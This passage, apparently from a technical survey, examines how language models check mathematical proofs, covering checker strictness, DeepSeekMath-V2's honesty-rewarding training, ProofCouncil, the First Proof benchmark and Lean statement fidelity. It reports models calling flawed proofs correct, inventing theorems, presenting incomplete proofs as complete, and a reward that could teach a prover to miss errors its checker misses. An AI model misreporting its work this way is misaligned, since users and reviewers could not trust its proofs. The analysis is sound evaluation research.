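The strict instructions almost eliminated false acceptances, but the model then rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct proofs. The general review did worse than the forgiving instructions in both columns, so wording can affect how well a model checks proofs as well as how strict it is.

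Checking each step separately is strict because every step is another chance to reject a correct proof. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, and its objections are independent, it will accept a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Experiments that measure only how many errors a checker catches can miss this problem. For example, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary reading caught eight of ten invalid research proofs, while a strict check of each step caught all ten. A difference of two proofs is too small to show which method catches more errors, and even a real advantage would matter little if the step-by-step check also rejected many valid proofs.

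In April 2026, Naik and colleagues compared two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters, using three collections of olympiad-level proofs and three sets of instructions. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the open models had false acceptance rates 13.3 points higher than the leading models, but false rejection rates only 1.1 points higher. They also changed their verdicts more often when asked again about the same proof.

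The strict olympiad instructions lowered every model's balanced accuracy, with the largest drop, 27.3%, for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. Unsuitable instructions can therefore harm a stronger model's accuracy too. *QEDBench* found little change in GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts, from 0.69 to 0.67, under a rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The two results may not conflict, because that rubric concerned which tools a student may use, not how much justification each step needs. Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform shift in the scores, and the average scores for every prover's proofs did fall slightly under the stricter rubric.

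Naik and colleagues then asked whether small models lacked the ability to find errors or had it but failed to use it. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for better instructions for GPT-OSS-120B. It found 12 sets that together led the model to identify all but a few of the errors in 140 wrong proofs. The strictest set, which told the model to assume that the proof was wrong, caught only 108 on its own. Another set told the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if the repair was more than trivial, which made use of the model's tendency to invent missing arguments. The result is somewhat uncertain because another model, GPT-5 Mini, had identified the errors, and people inspected only 15 of its annotations.

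The final version makes 12 calls with eight different sets of instructions, some strict and some lenient, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the calls approve it. Requiring all 12 to approve would have rejected too many correct proofs, since single sets of instructions already rejected up to 37.3% of them. On ProofBench, the final version raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. Repeating the best single set 12 times helped less, as one would expect if a model's repeated verdicts share most of their errors. Combining all the instructions into one long request hardly helped.

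Voting rules can also change how strict a checker is. Mahdavi and colleagues observed that at least one of several readings often finds the mistake but is outvoted by the majority. To avoid this, *AdvancedMathBench* accepts a proof only if its specially trained checker accepts it in all eight readings. If each reading independently accepted 90% of correct proofs, only 43% of them would pass all eight. When the readings' errors are correlated, the rule rejects fewer correct proofs but also catches fewer additional mistakes.

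Even a rule that counts every objection misses some errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two methods on research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With the objections from eight runs combined, each method still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Each also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have identified real errors that the authors had not recorded.

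### Choosing how strict to be

Which mistake matters more depends, as before, on whether anyone reads the accepted proofs. Take again the prover with 50 correct proofs among 1,000, and suppose that GPT-OSS-120B checks them with the same error rates as on ProofBench:

| Instructions | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgive small slips | 39 | 75 | 34% |
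| Require rigorous justification throughout | 13 | 4 | 78% |

A group that publishes accepted proofs without reading them would do better with the strict instructions, although about one in five of the proofs it published would still be wrong. A mathematician looking for a solution to an open problem might prefer the forgiving instructions. With those, the checker accepts 26 more correct proofs but also 71 more wrong ones, so they are the better choice if finding one more correct proof is worth more than the time it takes to reject about three wrong ones.

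In teaching, an unfair rejection harms a student who solved the problem. It is therefore sensible to have a strict checker list possible faults and leave the grade to a person, though human graders also disagree on about one proof in ten.

Before relying on a checker, a user can estimate the trade-off by having experts grade a sample of proofs from the same prover on problems of similar difficulty. The sample must contain enough correct proofs to measure false rejections and enough convincing wrong ones to measure false acceptances. On the hardest problems, correct proofs may be so rare that a sample of ordinary size contains none, as in the test with 48 proofs. Such a sample can show that a checker is too lenient, but not whether making it stricter would cause it to reject the few correct proofs.

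## Systems that check proofs before releasing them

A single verdict from an untrained checker is a weak reason to trust a proof. A system that writes proofs can make the same checker more useful by running it many times, sending its objections back to the prover, and withholding any proof that never passes. Several such systems have appeared since late 2025. In the best documented ones, the same model writes and judges the proof. Any models from other families mostly have other roles.

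### A prover that earns marks for honesty

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to both write and check proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with the checker. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. They then trained the checker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The checker had to list a proof's faults and give a mark, and it received a larger reward the closer its mark was to the mathematician's.

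A checker could still receive the full reward if it gave a bad proof the right mark but invented the faults. Untrained checkers also sometimes reject a wrong proof for a mistaken reason. Shao and colleagues therefore used reports rated by mathematicians to train a second checker, which judged whether the faults in the first checker's reports were real and justified the mark. They then made the first checker's reward depend partly on the second checker's rating. The average rating of the first checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks were no less accurate. However, the ratings used to measure this improvement also came from the second checker.

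The prover came next. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest assessment part of its reward:

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

Here s is the checker's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the prover gives itself, and m is the second checker's rating of the prover's self-assessment. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. If the self-assessment always gets the top rating (m = 1), the rewards are:

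| Checker's mark | Prover's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that admits its proof has failed scores 0.24, while one that claims a failed proof is correct scores 0. The first can score higher by fixing the faults it finds before answering.

### Errors that both halves miss

The second row of the table shows the limit of this training, which is that the mark s comes from a checker that can be wrong. Suppose the checker misses an error in a proof, so s = 1. A prover that notices the error and marks itself 0 earns 0.76, while a prover that notices nothing earns 1. The reward discourages dishonest self-scores, but if the checker consistently misses an error, the reward encourages the prover to miss it too.

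In each round of training, the prover also started as a copy of the trained checker, and from the second round onwards the checker started from a model that combined proving and checking skills. In the last two rounds, the system marked new proofs without human help. It wrote many reports on each proof and had the second checker review those that listed faults. If this review confirmed no faults, the proof entered the training data with full marks. If every report missed an error, the next checker would have been trained to treat the flawed proof as correct.

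Repeated reports counter this by catching errors that a single reading misses by chance, and the mathematicians' marks from the earlier rounds helped by adding knowledge the model lacked. Shao and colleagues also compared the automatic marks with experts' judgements and found that the two agreed well.

The results suggest that the self-assessments were useful. For the hardest contests, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 reports checking each one. It then used the critical reports to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results and found that the model had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human entrant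 scored 90.

On the problems it did not fully solve, the model could typically identify the real faults in its own proofs but not fix them. Only four of the 24 problems fall into that group, too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would go undetected through 64 readings. In a further experiment on 31 shortlisted olympiad problems, proofs received higher marks over as many as eight attempts, but the marks came from DeepSeek's own checker, which would have missed any error it shared with the prover.

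### One module at a time

Another way to improve self-checking is to change what the checker reads. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* needs no training and works as follows:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of modules. Each states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, all in ordinary mathematical prose, and names the other modules it relies on. No chain of modules may lead back to itself.
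2. As an option, the model compares the rewritten proof with the original and repairs any discrepancy.
3. The same model checks each module separately. It sees what the other modules claim, but not their proofs, and assumes that those claims are true.
4. A final call weighs the objections against a stated level of strictness and gives a verdict. This step can discard trivial complaints, which would otherwise pile up as they do in ordinary step-by-step checking.

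The whole procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

An attempted solution to a problem from the 2024 olympiad shows how a module exposes an error. The solution concerns a set S of numbers:

| Part of the module for Lemma 5.1 | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise, from Lemma 4.2 | S does not contain both d and −d |
| Step in the argument | All nonzero elements of S therefore have the same sign |
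| Verdict | The step does not follow from the premise |

The set {1, −2} satisfies the premise and has elements of both signs. Someone reading the whole solution might remember the earlier lemma as stronger than it was. The module puts the lemma's exact wording next to the step that misuses it.

The clearest measurement of the gain uses answers from First Proof, a benchmark in which mathematicians contribute unpublished problems from their own research and expert referees judge the solutions. The test collection contains 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed, with 24 faults that referees had described. GPT-5.5 judged the proofs in both arrangements:

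| Method, one run | Referees' faults found | Reported faults that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 54% | 76% |
| Modules | 66% | 77% |

With the modules, GPT-5.5 found about 16 of the 24 faults instead of 13, without raising more false alarms. Further runs with the modules increased the share of faults found to 71%, whereas repeating the ordinary reading hardly helped. Three extra faults is a small gain, but the method also did better on other collections. On 200 competition proofs, a smaller model found about 90% of the wrong steps with or without modules, but flagged 28% fewer sound steps with them.

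Part of the benefit comes from the rewriting alone. The model did better with the rewritten proof than with the original text even when it judged the whole proof in one call instead of module by module. But while rewriting, the model might fix an error in the original and then approve an argument that the prover never made. The comparison in the second step guards against this, although the same model makes the comparison.

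The First Proof answers in this test came from three of the four systems in one round of the benchmark, and at least two of those three ran on GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 was therefore mostly checking proofs from a closely related model, and it still found two-thirds of the faults once it had to examine the premises one by one. It may have missed the rest because both models tend to overlook the same faults, or because those faults were simply hard to find. Giving the same modules to a checker from another model family would help to show which explanation is right.

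### Aletheia and the first round of First Proof

First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment. The organisers published ten research problems, gave people a week to attempt them with AI, and then released the solutions. They also tried the problems on Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, as described in *First Proof* (2026). Nobody formally graded the entries, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some were nearly impossible to check.

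Aletheia is a research system from Google DeepMind that runs on Gemini Deep Think. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as writing a solution, checking it, correcting the faults it finds and repeating the cycle. During the cycle, it can search the web to confirm that a cited theorem exists and use outside tools to test a calculation. Such searches can correct an error that the same model would miss by rereading the proof.

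Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia had solved six of the ten problems, according to the majority opinion of the experts it consulted. The experts disagreed with one another only about problem 8. Aletheia's own checks were fallible. It produced two solutions to problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* classes one as valid and the other as invalid. In the invalid solution, the first of two proofs has a well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the second depends on the first.

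The invalid solution posed another difficulty for GPT-5.4, a checker from a different family. Specialists in this area routinely assume that semisimple Lie groups, a class of continuous symmetry groups, can be written as groups of matrices. Not all of them can, so a checker that did not account for the convention could correctly reject the solution but object only to this assumption and miss the real error. To find out whether GPT-5.4 could locate the real error, the researchers had to state the assumption explicitly and remove the second proof.

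In the same round, OpenAI had ChatGPT exchange messages with one of the company's unreleased models to verify that model's proofs and improve their style. For some problems, people then picked the best of several attempts, so the results don't show ChatGPT's contribution separately from theirs.

### A council that advises and a critic that decides

For the second round, in May and June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four systems themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Two or three specialists refereed each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that any competent specialist could fix its errors without further review.

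| System | Main model | Passed (of 10) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved the problem, since GPT-5.5 Pro solved it alone and ProofCouncil did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on all the others. This explains the "six or seven" in Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The article calls the system IMProofBench, but *IMProofBench* (2025) is a set of research problems from an overlapping team.

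Howlett highlights the "council" of other models that ProofCouncil can consult, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It would be natural to conclude that the council checks the proofs. But Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe a different arrangement:

1. The author, GPT-5.5 Pro, writes a proof. It can run calculations, search the web and keep notes on failed attempts.
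2. The critic, also GPT-5.5 Pro, looks for gaps and errors. It normally remembers its earlier reviews, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds.
3. The author revises. If it wants help, it can put a specific question to the council, which consists of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro. The members answer separately, and only the author receives their advice. The author can also hand calculations to a separate agent.
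4. When a critic that remembers earlier rounds accepts the proof, a fresh critic audits it. The system counts the problem as solved only if this critic accepts the proof too and the author considers it finished.

The decision to accept therefore rests with copies of the model that wrote the proof.

### Where the critic went wrong

Problem 10 shows why the audit by a fresh copy matters. The critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted seven successive versions of the proof, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees agreed with the fresh critics and asked for major revisions. Earlier experiments had found only a modest benefit from starting a new conversation. After several rounds, though, a critic may be judging whether the author has answered its previous objections instead of whether the proof is right. This is a single case, since all seven versions are of the same proof.

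The critics also made both kinds of mistake. On problem 3, they rejected every version, although the referees passed the final one with minor revisions. On problem 8, a critic accepted a proof whose central claim had no support in the works it cited. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. If the critics were right about the other seven problems that ProofCouncil answered, they rejected one of six good answers and accepted one of three bad ones.

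Schmitt and colleagues went back to problem 8 to find out what GPT-5.5 Pro had missed. When given only the submission, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it recommended major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the proof had not established the claim. Its main error was underestimating how serious the gap was. A critic from another model family might have made the same mistake, and stricter instructions might have prevented it.

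ProofCouncil's critic can also adopt the same convenient reading of a problem as the author, a weakness that adding more fresh copies is unlikely to fix. Before the benchmark, the team tried the system on 30 open problems from mathematicians and received reviews of 21 answers. Five were complete solutions and two looked promising. No reviewer found a false answer among those that claimed to solve the stated problem. But two answers solved an easier version of the problem, and the critic did not object because it had read the problem the same way as the author.

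### Why the score does not measure cross-checking

On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil solved two more (problems 3 and 5) than GPT-5.5 Pro did with a single query. Among the council members, Claude suggested a correct direction on problem 3 and made useful comments on problem 5, and Gemini pointed to relevant analogies and helped confirm an approach. However, Schmitt and colleagues judged the strongest council member to be GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model that wrote the proofs. Claude and Gemini helped find the proofs, which does not test how well they would catch errors.

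ProofCouncil's two extra solutions could also come from more work, since it cost 27 times as much as the single queries. Problems 1, 2, 7 and 9, which GPT-5.5 Pro solved alone, cost less than $100 each. The other five cost $2,970 in total, including $951 for problem 4, which ended in rejection. That is roughly $1,500 for each additional solution, and it paid for many rounds of writing, criticism and calculation as well as the council's advice. The team reports no run without the council and none with a critic from another developer.

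More computation doesn't guarantee better results. UCLA's harness (the program that directs calls to a model) ran on GPT-5.5 Pro and cost more than ProofCouncil, but it passed the same five problems as the single queries.

Problem 3 provides one example of an error surviving such a system. Several items have weights that add up to 1, and each item is chosen independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the chosen items have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. GPT-5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness based their proofs on very similar pairs of lemmas, a comparison with a simpler random sum and an estimate for that sum. Both credited the lemmas to published works that, as far as the referees could tell, did not contain them. The referees also constructed a counterexample to the harness's version of the comparison. According to Abouzaid and colleagues,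 the harnesses did try to check citations, but the misattribution still got past UCLA's, as one would expect of a recurring mistake.

Checking seemed to make the answers more candid. On problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to a paper by the problem's author, and deduced the result from it. ProofCouncil made some real progress on the same problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. On problem 5, GPT-5.5 Pro presented a proof as complete although it depended on a misquoted theorem, while UCLA's answer acknowledged its gap. All of these count as rejections, but readers have much less work to do when an answer discloses its failure.

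### What the four approaches have in common

| System | Who accepts the proof | What makes the check more than a second glance | Role of other model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | The prover itself | Training on human marks, then 64 readings | None |
| Pseudo-Formalization | Any model the user chooses | Premises written out, with each module checked alone | Possible, but its tests did not isolate the effect |
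| Aletheia | The prover itself | Web searches and outside calculations | None in the published loop |
| ProofCouncil | Fresh copies of the prover | No memory of earlier rounds | Advice to the author |

Each system gives the checker something that the prover lacked when it wrote the proof, such as human marks, explicit premises, outside information or a clean start. This helps explain why self-checking improves these systems more than the small verifier gains for single verdicts would suggest. Repeated readings help catch slips, a clean start removes the influence of an earlier conversation, and a web search can expose an invented theorem. The hardest error to catch is a false belief about mathematics that appears in no reference and survives careful reading. Only the human marks in DeepSeek's training supplied an independent opinion on errors of that kind.

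The results don't show how the four approaches rank, because they were tested on different tasks. DeepSeek's model was tested on school and undergraduate contests, Aletheia and ProofCouncil attempted different research problems, and Pseudo-Formalization only checked existing proofs.

### Systems with checkers from several families

The third round of First Proof, in October 2026, penalized wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with 0 for a blank answer, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness for $36 (First Proof, 2026).

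First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists ProofCouncil as now combining GPT-6 Astra with two Claude models and a Gemini model. It again solved two more problems than the base model, so the totals are no evidence that the broader mix of models mattered more than before. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. MerLean, a harness that used GPT-6 Astra with another OpenAI model, did worse than the base model, solving only four problems.

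The new scoring rewarded systems for withholding answers that were likely to be wrong. Siege, Anthropic's program for Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the other five. Declining avoided possible penalties, but Siege might have solved some of those five problems, since each was solved by at least one other system.

Other systems use different model families as checkers. *QED* (2026) describes one that can run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as both provers and checkers. Each checker is given the problem and the finished proof but none of the reasoning behind it. A full run with three provers and three checkers covers all nine pairings needed to compare self-checking with cross-checking, though mathematicians would still have to grade the proofs.

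Votes from several model families can be fewer or less independent than they look. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof attempt in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed to have settled a problem and beaten a known bound. The stored result looked like a unanimous rejection by checkers from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, but only the Gemini and GPT checkers had found mathematical flaws. Claude's service had returned an error, which the program recorded as a rejection. Treating errors as rejections is safe if the aim is to keep wrong proofs out, but under a rule that requires unanimous approval, the same fault would block a correct proof. In this case, a second family wasn't needed to expose the wrong proof, because the Gemini checker had found flaws in it even though a Gemini model wrote it.

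Researchers could directly test the effect of switching the checker to another model family without another expensive run. The second round of First Proof provides 39 answers with published referee reports, 29 from systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro and ten from one built on Gemini. Checkers from both families could judge all 39 under the same instructions, and researchers could use the reports to identify which errors each checker missed and whether its objections were sound. The checkers would need to have no access to the reports, and ideally would predate June 2026, when the reports became public. Because only one of the ten Gemini answers passed, the test could compare how often each family's checkers accept flawed proofs from either family, but it would provide almost no evidence of how often they wrongly reject Gemini's correct proofs.

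## What a model must still check in a formal proof

The kernel checks every step of a formal proof, whichever model wrote it. A model must still check statement fidelity, which is whether the theorem in the file is the one stated in the paper.

### Why the prover's identity stops mattering

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof as a program that produces something of that type. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives the example of implication, where a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel checks that the program has the right type. It does not process the accompanying prose, so persuasive wording has no effect. A prover's mistake about a cited theorem cannot pass the check either, because the theorem must come with its own proof.

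A user therefore gains nothing by giving a formal derivation to a checker from another model family. Checking it with a second, independent kernel is still useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, mentions a past bug that undermined Lean's guarantee. A kernel written by other programmers would probably not share such a bug.

Running the check can take a lot of memory and processing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes running out of memory before borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The user should also look at Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem, which normally has three standard entries. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof whose list had a fourth entry,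 added by a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A careless translation into Lean might look like this:

```
def PrimeNum (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ p ∣ d

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (big : 2 < n) (even : Even n) :
    ∃ p q, PrimeNum p ∧ PrimeNum q ∧ p + q = n
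```

In Lean, `p ∣ d` means "p divides d". The definition should use `d ∣ p`, so that a prime has no divisor between 1 and itself. As written, it only requires that p divide no smaller number above 1, which is true of every p. So every whole number above 1 counts as prime, and the proof only needs n = 2 + (n − 2).

An extra hypothesis can cause the same problem. Suppose the translation uses the correct definition from Lean's library but adds the hypothesis `(small : n < 4)`. No even number lies strictly between 2 and 4, so the theorem applies to no number and is vacuously true.

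| | Reversed definition | Contradictory hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| What Lean reports | Proof accepted, standard axioms only | Proof accepted, standard axioms only |
| What a reader should notice | `p` and `d` are in the wrong order | No number satisfies all the hypotheses |
| A quick test | Try to prove that 4 is a `PrimeNum` | Try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses |

Real cases are harder to spot. *Fyan* (2026) describes a translation of an exercise about two permutations (rearrangements of a set) that cancel each other out and never move the same element. The translation required exactly one of them to move each element. Two such permutations cannot cancel out, because neither moves back the elements that the other has moved, so the theorem was vacuous.

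Lean's default values can also hide a mistake. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, since x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation can define n as 0, and Lean can accept proofs of theorems about it.

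Mistakes that make a statement false are easier to catch. Xena's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no proof will compile because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the translation is right. A system built by the company Axiom Math proved the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, and Xena calls that proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports having met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. The proof is reasonable evidence because leaving a group off the list would make the classification false, but a successful proof gives no protection against a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

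### Three layers of verification

Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three questions that people run together when they call a proof verified:

1. Derivational validity: does every step follow? The kernel answers this at almost no cost.
2. Representational fidelity: does the formal statement, with all the definitions it rests on, mean the same as the original question? This is statement fidelity.
3. Epistemic significance: is the result new, and does it matter?

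In the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the formal proofs took up 20.6 MB and the files with the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip more than 99% of the text. But the 38 theorem statements relied on 218 new definitions, including some for concepts that Lean's library already defined. The statement about a problem on lattices (regular grids of points) came with 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Someone who knows both the field and Lean needs to check each new definition, because it hasn't had the many readers that a library definition has.

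One of the ten results, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was disputed. The conjecture is that certain infinite groups are determined by an algebra built from them. Within a day, a critique asserted that the groups in the counterexample did not meet the requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, commentators found an apparent error in it, and some people asked language models which side was right. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

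According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the property and defines it in the standard way. The kernel accepted a proof that the groups have this property, so the critique can be right only if an underlying definition is wrong or the kernel has a bug. By checking the derivation, the kernel has already settled whether certain lemmas apply to the groups in the construction, which is what Kallel and El Louadi say the dispute is about. A specialist would have to read a 223-line file with 22 local definitions. One of them defines a property by testing only spaces at the same level of Lean's size hierarchy as the group, and it takes an expert to say whether that restriction matters.

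Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over the second layer, checking that the formal statement matches the informal question. A program could compare the two only if the question were first formalized, and someone would have to check that formalization too. They take this argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988. It shows that no formal proof can certify the match, but not that the final judgement must be human, since a language model reading both texts also judges informally. How far to trust the model's judgement has to be tested empirically.

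### Wrong translations are often easier to prove

When one system writes both the formal statement and the proof, a high success rate can be misleading. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) tested Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's classic analysis collection. Lean accepted complete proofs from Aristotle for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of the formal statements had the right meaning.

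The problem can be worse on hard questions, because a weak prover is more likely to succeed where a mistake has made the statement easier. The findings in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) are consistent with this. GPT-5.6 Sol translated competition problems, two small models tried to prove the resulting statements, and an automatic check looked for unfaithful statements among those they proved. The AIME counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

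| Problems | Flagged, larger prover | Flagged, smaller prover |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12 of 16 | 6 of 17 |
| AIME 2025 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 13 |

On the harder AIME problems, the check flagged 31 of the 54 proved statements, or 57%. The exact share is uncertain because the counts are small and both provers worked on the same problems, but the contrast with the easier MATH-500 is large enough to be a warning.

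A formal file may also be accurate but prove less than the paper. OpenAI's October 2026 release included Lean code for 290 theorems. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in commutative algebra without restrictions, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

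### How often models miss a wrong translation

The best recent models can usually tell whether a translation is wrong, but they often miss some of its defects. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%. But Astra identified every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When there were exactly two, it found just one of them 68% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if it found each independently. A model may stop looking once it has a reason to reject. A repaired translation therefore needs a new check of the whole statement, not just the part that changed.

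A checker that is right 93.1% of the time still accepts some unfaithful translations, and they make up a larger share of what it accepts when more translations are wrong. Suppose it accepts 93.1% of faithful translations and 6.9% of unfaithful ones. About 97% of the translations it accepts would be faithful if the share of wrong statements matched Aristotle's, and 91% would be if it matched the share flagged on the AIME problems.

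Models have done worse at checking in other tests. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested model judges on 2,183 pairs of natural-language and Lean statements, and the judges caught 63.3% of the altered ones. Their alternative, like the quick test on the number 4, checks the formal statement's consequences. A model lists claims that should follow from the original statement and claims that should imply it, and Lean tests whether the translation implies the first group and follows from the second. Both directions are needed because a theorem that is too strong still has all the right consequences. This method caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A model still has to read the original statement to write the claims, so a misreading can carry over into them.

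Automatic checks can catch defects that other checks miss. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a translation with contradictory hypotheses that only an automatic check for vacuous statements detected. In another case, the translator faithfully rendered a false bound from the original text, and only a check that substituted numbers caught it. On one collection, the numerical check raised 76 alarms, none of them false, while the vacuity check raised 23, of which ten were false. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that detecting many defects in collections of Lean problems still requires understanding what the statement means.

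The standard for a faithful translation also affects these numbers. *Fyan* re-examined 300 labelled statements under a strict criterion, which allowed only differences that a reader can immediately see don't change the meaning. Of the 150 statements labelled consistent, 56 failed. If a model had objected to those 56, its objections would have counted as false alarms under the old labels and as correct under the new ones.

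A project by Meta shows how badly checking by models can fail. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but a Lean user who went through them could not find one without a fatal error.

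### When the formal proof takes another route

Even if the formal statement is faithful and its proof is valid, the paper's own argument is still unchecked. A model translating a proof into Lean succeeds once the kernel accepts a proof, which may use a different argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) uses "proof faithfulness" to mean that the formal proof reaches its conclusion in the same way as the written one.

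Bastounis and colleagues give an example of a true claim with a wrong proof. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and the proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted the result. A reader who knew only that the Lean proof was accepted might conclude that the original argument was sound.

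They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean files and found two mismatches. First, the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves a weaker bound. Second, the paper and the Lean files give different bounds on a pressure term and prove them by different methods. The files also contain a similar pressure bound that the final proof doesn't use, so someone comparing the two versions also has to trace which lemmas the theorem uses.

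Because of these mismatches, a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger bound cannot cite the Lean proof for it. The theorem is unaffected, because the kernel accepted a complete proof that uses the Lean versions. The paper's bounds may still be true, and Bastounis and colleagues say that they make no claim either way. Two hand-picked examples cannot show how common such mismatches are.

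Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a mathematical text is well defined, and therefore whether it has a faithful translation. This rules out a perfect translator, but we can infer little from it about ordinary papers. A translator could still be useful if it skipped the cases it cannot settle.

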